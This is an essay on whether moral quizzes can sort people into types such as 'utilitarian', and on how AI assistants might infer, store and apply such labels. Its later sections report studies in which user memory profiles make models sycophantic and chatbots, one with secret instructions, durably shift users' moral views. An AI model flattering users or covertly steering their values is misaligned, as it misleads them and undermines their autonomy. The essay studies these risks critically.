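| Both subscale scores at 4 or more | 18% |
| Total score of 5 or more | 4% |

Kahane and colleagues consider a total of at least 5 a more robust sign of a utilitarian tendency than a total above 4. In their earlier sample of 960 people, 5% scored at least 5.

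Many people also score close to a cut. One person's subscale score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, nearly half the sample is within 0.8 points of the cut on impartial beneficence, and just over 40% on instrumental harm. About 70% are that close to at least one cut, so a modest error could change most people's type.

A label also discards differences among people in the same group. Splitting a normally distributed score into high and low at its median lowers its correlation with other measures by about a fifth. Impartial beneficence correlates .50 with answers to the "greater good" dilemmas, so a high-or-low label would correlate about .40 and explain 16% of the variation instead of 25%.

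This loss might be acceptable if people who score high on both subscales were a distinct kind of person. The combination of the two attitudes should then have effects beyond those of each attitude alone. Kahane and colleagues found no such effect on judgments of either sacrificial or greater-good dilemmas. The "utilitarians" also did not differ significantly from the "instrumentalists" in how wrong they thought the sacrifice was. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect, but the size of the "utilitarian" group also suggests that the overlap between the two attitudes is mostly coincidence. If the attitudes were unrelated, about 40 of the 282 people would score high on both, and 50 did.

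### How often a label would change

If we know how strongly people's scores on two occasions correlate, we can estimate how many would keep the same label. For normally distributed scores cut at the median, the probability that a person stays on the same side is:

probability of the same label = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation between scores on the two occasions, and the arcsine is in radians. Studies of sacrificial dilemmas found a correlation of .66 over about a week, which implies that about 73% of people would keep the same label and 27% would switch.

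With two dimensions and four types, a person has to stay on the same side of both cuts to get the same type twice. If the dimensions are independent, the probability of that is .73 × .73, or 53%. Nearly half of people would get a different type the second time.

| Correlation between the two occasions | Same label, one cut | Same type, two cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure chance) | 50% | 25% |
| .30 | 60% | 36% |
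| .66 | 73% | 53% |
| .90 | 86% | 73% |

Even a correlation of .90 would leave more than a quarter of people with a new type.

These figures depend on four assumptions: the scores follow a normal distribution, the cut is at the median, changes on one dimension are unrelated to changes on the other, and both dimensions are as stable as answers to sacrificial dilemmas. The last may not be true of the Oxford subscales. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observed fewer outright reversals than the formula predicts, an average of 14% per dilemma. Their scale had a neutral answer, and in some dilemmas most people were firmly on one side, so fewer were near the cut.

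Moving the cutoff away from the median means fewer people change labels when they retake the quiz, but it makes the rarer label less stable. Suppose a quiz labels the top 5% of scorers "utilitarian". If scores on the two attempts have a correlation of .66, about 94% of all people would get the same result twice, mostly because they would not get the label either time. Of those who got the label the first time, only about 35% would get it again.

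### When few people belong to the type

Even a fairly accurate quiz will often be wrong when it calls someone a utilitarian, because utilitarians are rare. Suppose that 5% of people are utilitarians and that a quiz classifies 80% of utilitarians and 80% of everyone else correctly. Out of 1,000 people:

- 50 are utilitarians, and the quiz identifies 40 of them.
- 950 are not, and the quiz wrongly calls 190 of them utilitarian.

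The quiz labels 230 people utilitarian, but only 40 of them (17%) are. For half of its utilitarian labels to be correct, it would have to classify about 96% of non-utilitarians correctly.

The 5% is an assumption, loosely based on the share of people with a total of 5 or more on the Oxford scale. Few of them are likely to accept all of utilitarianism, so the true figure may be lower. An accuracy of 80% is also fairly generous. Among the trained philosophers who took the Oxford scale, self-described utilitarians scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, and a cutoff halfway between two groups that far apart would classify about 78% of each correctly. Lay people have thought less about the theory, and a five-question trolley quiz covers much less of it than the Oxford scale does.

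### Whether moral types exist

A cut-off would be less arbitrary if people fell into separate groups, as they do with blood types. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reports that the psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed taxometric methods to distinguish categories from dimensions.

One of these methods needs three measures, such as people's attitudes to sacrificing one person for others, to lying, and to favouring their own family. Researchers line people up by the first measure and calculate how strongly the other two vary together at each level. Suppose that a type exists, that the other two measures are unrelated within each group, and that members of the type score d₁ and d₂ points higher on them than non-members do. If a share p of the people at some level belong to the type, then at that level:

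covariance = p(1 − p)d₁d₂

The covariance is close to 0 at the low end, because hardly anyone there belongs to the type (p is near 0), and at the high end, because nearly everyone does (p is near 1). It peaks in between, where members and non-members are equal in number. If people differ only by degree, there should be no such peak. Because real data are messy, researchers also simulate data with and without a type and check which simulation the real curve resembles more.

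Psychologists have used such methods mainly to study personality and mental disorders. Haslam and colleagues reviewed 311 findings and found that 38.9% favoured categories, though the share was much lower in recent research. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, 2020) pooled 317 findings from studies that compared their data with simulations, and dimensional results outnumbered categorical ones five to one. These studies were also nearly five times as likely to find dimensions as studies that did not use simulations, which suggests that many of the types found earlier were spurious.

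This is a good reason to expect that moral outlooks are dimensional too, but not proof. People can learn a moral theory and decide to follow it, whereas they do not become extraverts by being persuaded of a theory. Moral types could therefore exist among people who have studied ethics even if most personality types do not exist.

Latent-class analysis starts by assuming that types exist. Researchers choose a number of classes, and the method estimates how large each class is and how its members tend to answer. Suppose that 30% of people belong to a class whose members side with utilitarians on 90% of questions, while everyone else does so on 20%. For someone who sides with utilitarians on both of two questions, the probability of belonging to the class is:

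(.3 × .9²) / (.3 × .9² + .7 × .2²) = .90

For someone who does so on only one of the two, it is 19%. The analysis produces a probability for each person, and replacing that probability with a label hides the uncertainty.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) applied this method to 787 people. They based the classes only on how participants judged other people's answers and arguments, and analysed participants' own answers separately. After responding to a set of dilemmas, participants met pairs of fictional people who had given opposite answers and criticized each other. One pair disagreed about harming someone as a means to saving others, and another about causing the same harm as a side effect. A third pair disagreed about whether costly help for strangers is a duty or merely permissible. Participants judged whether each criticism was compelling and which person's work should be approved.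 Approval determines who gets paid on the survey platform.

The researchers compared models with two, three and four classes, and the four-class model fitted best.

| Class | Share | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Costly help for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 54.1% | reject | reject | permissible |
| Utilitarianism | 21.7% | accept | accept | permissible |
| Altruism | 13.7% | no strong leaning | no strong leaning | a duty |
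| Double Effect | 10.4% | reject | accept | permissible |

These results are the best evidence here for moral types, because the classes differ in their patterns of judgment and not just in how utilitarian they are. Counting pro-sacrifice answers would put the Double Effect class in the middle, with people who are merely undecided. The classes also differed on a question that the researchers had not used to form them, a trolley case in which people could sacrifice themselves. The Altruism class tended to choose self-sacrifice, the Utilitarianism and Double Effect classes had the strongest preference for sacrificing a stranger, and the Deontology class preferred to do nothing.

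However, the comparison only shows that four classes fit better than two or three. It does not test whether a few continuous dimensions would fit just as well. Five classes might also have fitted better, since four was the largest number tried. The task also gave participants ready-made positions to side with, which probably made their views look more distinct.

A committed utilitarian would accept both kinds of harm and also regard costly help for strangers as a duty, but no class showed that pattern. The 21.7% in the Utilitarianism class agreed with utilitarians only about sacrificing others. Only the Double Effect class endorsed the difference between means and side effects when judging other people's arguments, but all four classes responded to it to some extent when judging the dilemmas, so the classes differ partly by degree on this point.

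### Forsyth's four types

The Ethics Position Questionnaire, which the psychologist Donelson Forsyth published in 1980, makes four types out of two dimensions. Ten of its statements measure idealism, which here means the belief that one should never harm others and that good results do not require harm. Another ten measure relativism, the belief that no moral rules hold for everyone. Forsyth divided people into high and low scorers on each dimension:

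| | Low relativism | High relativism |
|---|---|---|
| High idealism | Absolutists | Situationists |
| Low idealism | Exceptionists | Subjectivists |

Forsyth associated absolutists with deontology and exceptionists with utilitarianism. A utilitarian would probably be an exceptionist, because she rejects an absolute ban on harm but applies the same principle to everyone. But a threshold deontologist, who believes in universal rules that give way when enough is at stake, could also be an exceptionist, so the type does not identify a moral framework.

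The questionnaire has been popular with researchers, especially in business ethics. In 2008, Forsyth and two colleagues pooled 139 samples, with 30,230 people from 29 countries, and found that average idealism and relativism varied by region. This is a problem for testers who split scores at the median of their own sample. A person with high idealism and moderate relativism could be classed as an absolutist in a country where most people are more relativist than she is, and as a situationist in a country where most people are less relativist.

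The dimensions also have more support than the types. Davis, Andersen and Curtis (2001), in *Measuring Ethical Ideology in Business Ethics*, found that idealism predicted moral judgments modestly and that relativism had noticeably less influence. They also found a third factor, about truthfulness. If relativism makes little difference, absolutists and situationists will judge most cases alike, and the four types reduce to two, high and low idealism. Davis and colleagues therefore questioned how useful the typology is.

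*Profiling Ethical Sensitivity*, an April 2026 conference paper, was guided by Forsyth's theory but grouped people by patterns in their judgments, not by preset cut-offs. It reports three groups among 514 students who judged cheating, plagiarism and falsification: 68.1% were strict, 28.4% moderate and 3.5%, or about 18 students, lenient. The model assigned most students to a group with little ambiguity. But strict, moderate and lenient are positions on one scale, and a similar analysis of people's heights could produce short, medium and tall groups.

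### Philosophers who profess a theory

Philosophers are much more likely than other people to hold a moral theory, so they offer a favourable test of whether a trolley answer can reveal one. The PhilPapers surveys ask professional philosophers both what one should do in the switch case and which theory they accept or lean towards. Maclean's reprinted the results for the 931 philosophers in the 2009 survey:

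| Question | Answer | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | Switch | 635 (68.2%) |
| | Don't switch | 71 (7.6%) |
| | Other | 225 (24.1%) |
| Moral theory | Deontology | 241 (25.8%) |
| | Consequentialism | 220 (23.6%) |
| | Virtue ethics | 169 (18.1%) |
| | Other | 301 (32.3%) |

Even if all 220 consequentialists chose to switch, they would make up only 35% of the 635 who did. A quiz that called everyone who switched a consequentialist would be wrong about at least 65% of them. Several rival theories also allow throwing the switch. Refusing to switch may be better evidence that someone is not a consequentialist, but only 71 philosophers gave that answer.

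*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covers a larger group of 1,785 philosophers. The highest correlation it lists between choosing to switch and an answer to another main question is .33. The correlation with any of the moral theories can be no higher, so a philosopher's answer to the switch case accounts for at most 11% of the variation in whether she accepts a given theory.

The studies that Conway and Kahane discuss found that philosophers' answers to dilemmas still give some information about the theories they hold. Consequentialism is also probably more common among philosophers than utilitarianism is among the public, so a label would be right more often for philosophers. If 24% of a group are consequentialists and a quiz correctly classifies 80% of both consequentialists and others, about 56% of the people it labels consequentialist will be consequentialists.

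### The case for naming types

Labels have some advantages over scores. "You are close to utilitarianism" is easier to remember and discuss than "5.2 and 4.6", and it leads people to arguments they can test against their own views. For someone who has studied utilitarianism and accepts it, the label is also accurate, and others can use it to predict her views on questions that weren't in the quiz. Types can also capture combinations of views that a single score hides, such as rejecting harm as a means but accepting it as a side effect.

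A tester can describe such a pattern without claiming that the person holds a theory. Kansas State University's *Statistics of moral commitments* describes a survey that scores people's "implicit commitment" to moral principles, including the doctrine of double effect. According to the same source, a high score does not mean the person would endorse the doctrine if someone stated it to her.

Public quizzes can avoid types. Clearer Thinking offers a free tool that describes a person's moral judgments on fifteen dimensions and compares them with other people's. Fifteen scores are harder to take in than one name, but turning them into types would be impractical. Splitting each dimension in half would produce 32,768 types, and if the dimensions were independent and each had a retest correlation of .66, fewer than 1% of people would get the same type when they retook the test.

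A quiz maker who still wants to use labels could reserve them for people with clear scores, such as those at least one standard deviation above or below the average. With a retest correlation of .66, about 10% of the people labelled would score on the other side of the average the next time, compared with 27% when everyone gets a label. However, about two-thirds of quiz takers would get no label.

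## How AI systems infer a user's moral views

A quiz maker chooses the questions and the possible results in advance. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude could describe a user's ethics without any quiz, from ordinary conversations about a sick parent or a dishonest colleague. Suppose a user writes, "I told my boss about the mistake, because hiding it would have hurt more people." To form a lasting description of her moral views, an assistant would have to:

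1. take in the message
2. pick out its moral content, which is that she was honest and gave harm to others as her reason
3. compress this into a description
4. store the description
5. read it back in a later conversation and use it in an answer.

The third step involves the most guesswork. The description "reported a mistake at work to protect others" only repeats what she wrote. "Values honesty" is a guess about other situations, and the label "utilitarian" implies views about organ transplants and foreign aid, topics she never mentioned.

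Five yes-or-no answers to a quiz can form 32 patterns. If three or more pro-sacrifice answers earn the label "utilitarian", 16 of those patterns receive it, and a system that keeps only the label cannot recover which of the 16 the user gave.

### What assistants store about users

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may omit details. Memory can include sensitive information that a user shares. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives harmless examples: a name, a favourite colour and dietary preferences.

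Claude saves memories by topic during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the topics as the user's role, projects, working style, and the people and places in their life. Claude does not store religious beliefs, politics or "other similar areas" unless the user opts in. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these exclusions more loosely, as things "like health or beliefs". Neither document mentions moral views, so it is unclear whether a note such as "thinks outcomes matter more than rules" would be excluded by default.

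Microsoft says that Copilot remembers a user's name, interests and goals but not demographic or other sensitive data, and that it designed Copilot never to personalize answers by political affiliation. Google invites people to ask Gemini to remember their work, hobbies and life goals, and its *Building Personal Intelligence* mentions guardrails for sensitive topics.

None of the four companies describes storing a label for a user's moral framework. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 saved memories from 766 people who donated their ChatGPT data. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Users had explicitly requested only 0.6% of the memories, and ChatGPT had written the rest on its own. GPT-5 sorted the memories, so the percentages are a first estimate, and none of the sorting categories was for moral views.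 These sources therefore provide no evidence that any deployed assistant labels its users as utilitarians or deontologists. An assistant that writes its own notes could still do so, most obviously if a user describes herself that way.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. If an assistant did save a label for a user's moral views, the user might later find the label but not the answers it was based on.

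### Which description predicts a person's judgments best

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a person to a language model. The study used six collections of ratings, on subjects including political opinions, hate speech and the morality of actions. One model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a plain-language description of values that might explain them. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings when given the value profile, the ratings used to write it, demographic facts or no information about the person.

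The researchers scored each description by how much it reduced the error in the predictions. For example, suppose that the average error is .90 with no information, .75 with the profile and .70 with the original ratings. The profile then preserves this share of the useful information:

(.90 − .75)/(.90 − .70) = 75%

In the four collections large enough for firm conclusions, the original ratings gave the best predictions. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest profile writer, preserved more than 70% of the ratings' useful information. Demographic facts added little, except for American political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

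These profiles were based on far more data than a short quiz would provide. The model that wrote them was given, on average, roughly 20 to 200 ratings per person, depending on the collection. The results for moral judgments also provide little evidence about people, because the researchers treated each value, right or duty in that collection as if it were a separate rater.

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether a few shared profiles could replace individual ones, though they did not test framework labels. Two shared profiles preserved 60% of the useful information for judgments of offensive chatbot conversations and 51% for political opinions, and in both cases eight did about as well as individual profiles. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. A handful of types may therefore be enough when people disagree mainly along one dimension, such as left versus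 right, but moral judgments seem harder to sort into a few types.

The wording of a profile can reverse a prediction. For "choosing not to get a vaccine", the model gave a 92% probability to "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty and 94% to "immoral" when it stressed the collective good. A mistaken profile can therefore produce a confident but wrong prediction. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the model writing the profile may pick one arbitrarily.

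Even if "utilitarian" were the right label for someone, a model that applied it to a new case could easily reach a different verdict from hers. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) compared language models' verdicts with those of human annotators, who judged whether behaviour in everyday stories was acceptable from a deontological or a utilitarian perspective. The alignment scores were 56.25 for deontology and 60.75 for utilitarianism. These appear to be percentages of matching verdicts, in which case tossing a coin would score about 50. On the clearest cases, the scores rose to 67.53 and 77.92.

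### Steering a model with 60 values

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used value profiles to make a model's verdicts vary as much as people's do. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments by forum members, each with a reason. They asked language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the forum members' share.

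Without profiles, a panel of models came closest to the human share, differing from it by 22 percentage points on average. The models did well when people largely agreed but much worse when people were divided.

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract values from the reasons, then grouped them into 60 values. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

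To narrow the gap, the researchers estimated how often people appeal to each value when discussing a given topic. They then drew many small profiles from these frequencies, each with a few values and weights, and prompted the model to judge the dilemma by one profile at a time. This reduced the average difference from 22 points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. Profiles built from six broad moral categories, such as care, fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement, which suggests that the detail in the 60 values matters.

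Part of the gain may come from overlapping data, since the value frequencies used to build the profiles came from the same collection as the test data. The method also matches groups rather than individuals. Suppose 60% of people accept an act and a model accepts it in 60% of its runs. The shares match, but if we pair runs with people at random, the verdicts agree only 52% of the time (.6 × .6 + .4 × .4). Nobody's individual profile went into the model, so the study does not show that 60 values can predict what a particular user will think.

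### Errors that the model adds

People's answers vary from week to week and with the order of the questions, and a language model adds its own variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and changed how each was told or how they asked for a verdict, while trying to keep the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault.

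| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions to judge at all | 55.0% |

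Small edits changed verdicts no more than chance did, but retelling the story in the first or third person, without the forum's usual phrases, changed about a quarter of them. The 55% figure is less certain because, without instructions, the models gave free-form advice that another model had to convert into a verdict. When two people converted 100 answers, they chose the same verdict, out of five options, only 66% of the time.

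In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", without changing the facts of the quarrel, three models blamed him.

Four models that reason at length before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the request changed. All of these models are older than today's leading ones, so current rates may differ.

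van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested verdicts about stories, not descriptions of users. But an assistant that infers a user's values from her account of a quarrel also has to decide what was at stake and who did what. If the point of view changes a model's verdict, it could also change the description the model writes of the person telling the story.

A model's answers can vary further when it reads back a description of someone. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 characters and answer a moral values questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. When the same question was repeated in the same role, ratings typically varied by about 0.01 points for the steadiest model and 0.3 for the least steady. Changing the character shifted ratings more, by about 0.7 to 1 point. *Synthetic Socratic Debates*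 (2025) reports that a character's ideology and personality affect a model's moral verdicts more than age or country do. A few words about someone's outlook can therefore change a model's answers considerably, even if they are inaccurate.

### Whether reasons reveal more than verdicts

In a conversation, unlike a multiple-choice quiz, users can explain their reasons, which can distinguish people who reach the same verdict. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, groups that refused to sacrifice one person to save five gave different reasons. Some appealed to a moral principle or an equal right to life, as a deontologist might. Others feared legal trouble or thought the five were to blame for standing on the tracks. A system that counted every refusal as deontological would put all of these groups in one category.

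Other evidence suggests that reasons differ more than verdicts do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of human annotators and language models on 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. For some cases, annotators and models also chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number that at least one side chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and justice, the overlap is 1/3.

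| Average overlap in principles | Everyday wrongs | Excuses for neglecting a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | .420 | .265 |
| Between the three leading models | .687 | .478 |
| Between people and all seven models | .350 | .235 |

People usually agreed on the verdict but often chose different principles, so their reasons could distinguish people who gave the same verdict. Some of this disagreement is inevitable when people can pick several principles out of ten, and without a second session we cannot tell how much of the rest reflects lasting differences.

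The leading models agreed with one another about principles far more than people did. If the same pattern carries over when models summarize a user's moral views, they might replace her reasons with the ones they tend to give, such as autonomy in the Reddit dilemmas. These studies examined the reasons models gave for their own verdicts, so this risk still needs a direct test.

Sorting reasons into frameworks is difficult for people too. For *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley dilemmas in a farming population in Nicaragua, two people coded participants' comments. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was .75 for utilitarian reasons but only .41 for deontological ones. A comment like "It's better for one to die than five" is easy to recognize as utilitarian, but deontological reasons come in more forms.

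In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of sorting, but for reasons written by language models. They classified eight types of reasoning as consequentialist and eight as deontological, then had a language model assign each passage to one or more of the 16 types. The model's choices matched human coding well (an F1 score of .82, where 1 is perfect).

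The score measures how well the model recognizes the types of reason, not whether each type belongs to its assigned framework. Some of the classifications are doubtful. "Save the Vulnerable" counts as deontological, but a utilitarian might protect vulnerable people because they would suffer most. Favouring people for their past contributions counts as consequentialist, although rewarding what someone has already done looks more like a concern for what they deserve. The scheme has no category for virtue ethics or for reasons that fit neither framework, so every recognized reason counts as evidence for either deontology or consequentialism.

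Samway and colleagues also found that models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and mostly consequentialist ones when they explained a decision afterwards. If people's explanations shift in a similar way, an assistant could draw different conclusions about a user's moral views depending on whether she is thinking a problem through or defending a choice she has already made.

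No one appears to have directly tested whether models label ordinary reasons "utilitarian" or "deontological" too readily. Researchers could do so by mixing reasons that human coders consider neutral with clear examples of each framework, and counting how often a model assigns a framework to the neutral ones. It is also unclear whether people can be classified more accurately from free-text reasons than from verdicts, since none of these studies compared the two against an independent measure of a person's moral outlook.

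### Five answers and three summaries

Suppose that Grace, a hypothetical user, tells an assistant what she thinks about five cases.

| Case | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley from five people to one | Yes | "One family loses someone instead of five." |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five | No | "He had nothing to do with it. You can't just use him." |
| Kill a patient so that his organs save five | No | "Nobody would trust a hospital again." |
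| Must well-off people give to strangers abroad? | Yes | "Someone helped me when I was poor." |
| Help 100 strangers abroad instead of 10 neighbours | Yes | "They suffer just as much." |

Three of her five answers match utilitarianism: the one about the trolley and the two about helping strangers. Three of her reasons also concern outcomes or suffering, but not all for the same three answers. She rejects the organ transplant because of its consequences, and supports giving abroad out of something closer to gratitude. An assistant that counted her answers and one that counted her reasons would both call her a utilitarian, but on partly different evidence.

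Suppose the assistant has to predict her view of a sixth case. A doctor could secretly test a drug on a patient. The test would kill him, but the results would save five others. In a second version, the patient knows the risk and volunteers.

| What the assistant stored | Secret test | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| "Utilitarian" | Approves | Approves |
| Accepts harm to save others: 33% (range 6% to 79%). Puts strangers first: 100% (range 34% to 100%) | Probably disapproves, but very uncertain | The same |
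| A list of her five answers and reasons | Disapproves | May approve |

The ranges are standard 95% intervals for small samples, and they treat her answers as random draws from a larger set of similar cases. The first score is based on three answers and the second on two, so the scores support almost no prediction, but the ranges show how weak the evidence is.

The list gives the most specific prediction. Grace objected to using a man who had nothing to do with the emergency and worried about trust in hospitals, and both objections apply to the secret test. Neither applies as strongly to a volunteer, so the list also suggests that her answer might change if the person had volunteered. In Sorensen and colleagues' study, the original ratings gave the best predictions, which supports keeping Grace's own words, although nobody has compared these three summaries directly.

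Even the list could mislead the assistant, because each of her objections appears only once and a different concern might decide the new case. The assistant could also distort a reason when recording it. If it shortened "Nobody would trust a hospital again" to "believes patients have rights", it would still predict that she rejects the secret test. But its prediction would be wrong in a case where violating one patient's rights could never affect anyone's trust.

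## What happens when an AI system uses a moral label

Suppose the assistant stores "utilitarian" for Grace, who would divert the trolley but not push the man. A month later, she asks whether to move her father into a care home so that she can take a better-paid job and give more to charity. An assistant relying on the label might stress how many people her donations would help and say little about what she owes her father. But Grace has said she supports giving to strangers because someone once helped her, so a debt of gratitude to her father may matter to her too, and the advice should consider that.

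### How a profile changes advice

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of a stored framework label by itself, but researchers have tested similar descriptions. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used 152 real people's answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as achievement, security and concern for others. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave advice on situations where two values conflict. A second model rated how strongly the advice expressed each value, and the researchers correlated these ratings with each person's own priorities.

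| What the model had to go on | Correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | .13 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | .13 |
| All 19 value scores | .29 |
| Only the few values most relevant to the question | .37 |
| The same few values, plus extra training to express them | .52 |

The model did better with a few relevant values than with the whole profile. A framework label, by contrast, applies the same word to every question. Human readers saw a much smaller change than these correlations suggest. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the emphasis on the targeted values at 4.62 when the model was given the relevant values and 4.44 when it was given none. A shift that small may do little harm in one answer, but the user is unlikely to notice it.

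In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model to reason as a utilitarian or a deontologist, then tested it on new dilemmas. Its alignment score rose by .757 for utilitarianism and .450 for deontology. The score rescales the differences between frameworks, so these gains are not percentages of matching verdicts. The frameworks often favoured the same action, so changing the framework may change the reasons a user hears without changing the recommendation.

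In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) let a user set the mix of moral frameworks a model uses, for example 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological, and report that the models' reasoning followed the setting closely. But their main measures track whether a model calls its reasoning "utilitarian" or "deontological". An answer could contain the right word and still give advice that doesn't fit it.

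### When the assistant agrees too much

Information about a user can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students and had models give personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. With the profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Invented conversations unrelated to the student also raised Gemini's rate by 9%, so part of the increase may not come from knowing the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that three popular memory systems may also increase sycophancy.

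Models also respond to a user's stated moral preferences. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026), models chose which of two groups to save from death. The researchers added short cues, such as a user saying which group she would prefer to save. Seven kinds of cue shifted choices by an average of 15 percentage points. About 18% of the significant shifts went against the cue, so stating a preference can push a model the other way. Stated preferences had less influence when the models reasoned before answering.

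A model's answer can also depend on who is said to hold a view. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) presented a model with positions it had not favoured on 78 moral dilemmas and told it who held them. GPT-4o switched to the position 44% of the time when it was presented as the user's earlier answer, but 17% of the time when it was presented as another AI's. The source had much less effect on the five newer models in the study, and GPT 5.1 also did well in Jain and colleagues' test. The danger therefore varies by model and may be shrinking.

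An AI assistant should adapt somewhat to the user. If Grace believes that distant strangers matter as much as her neighbours, its advice about charity should take that seriously. But it should still mention her father's claim on her, even if a utilitarian would give that claim no special weight.

### Chatbots that argue for one framework

If an assistant with "utilitarian" in its memory keeps offering Grace utilitarian arguments, the label might also change her. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive such arguments are. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one following deontological principles and the other utilitarian ones.

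In the first study, 124 people answered the 20 process dissociation dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then answered it again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more. The table shows their average U (weight on outcomes) and D (aversion to harm), on a scale where 0 is the average over all sessions and 1 is about one standard deviation.

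| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the matching score by more than 0.8 standard deviations and did not significantly change the other. Two weeks later, people had kept about 72% of the rise in D and 81% of the rise in U.

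The effect is large enough that someone might well fit the label "utilitarian" at the next test after an assistant had wrongly given them that label and then used utilitarian arguments with them. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 38% of those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot had an above-average U beforehand, 74% just afterwards and 66% two weeks later.

The study does not show that ordinary assistants have this effect. Its chatbots were built to apply one framework to every case, and people discussed the same dilemmas that were later used to measure their views. Some may have remembered arguments about those 20 cases without changing their general outlook. The first study also lacked a comparison group that used no chatbot, although retaking the test cannot explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

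The second study included a group with no chatbot, and its 274 American participants also judged 11 proposed policies. Compared with that group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored about 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and about 0.75 lower on U. The utilitarian chatbot raised U by 0.67 standard deviations. Lyu and colleagues then estimated how much these changes in D and U affected people's willingness to vote for the policies. The deontological chatbot, through its effect on D, lowered willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect through U.

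The 11 policies included abortion rights, the death penalty, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. A general reluctance to change things could lead someone to oppose all of them, while it is hard to think of a moral rule that would. Lyu and colleagues had predicted a preference for existing policies for this reason. The result also fits the criticism that D mixes aversion to harm with a preference for doing nothing. A follow-up with the CNI model could show which of the two the chatbot had strengthened.

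Two other experiments suggest that lasting change depends on the chatbot taking a side. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and then discussed them with chatbots. One chatbot had secret instructions to raise low ratings and lower high ones. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, while high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, but the researchers report that this did not explain the result. Ratings did not change after conversations with a neutral chatbot, though people found the two chatbots equally convincing.

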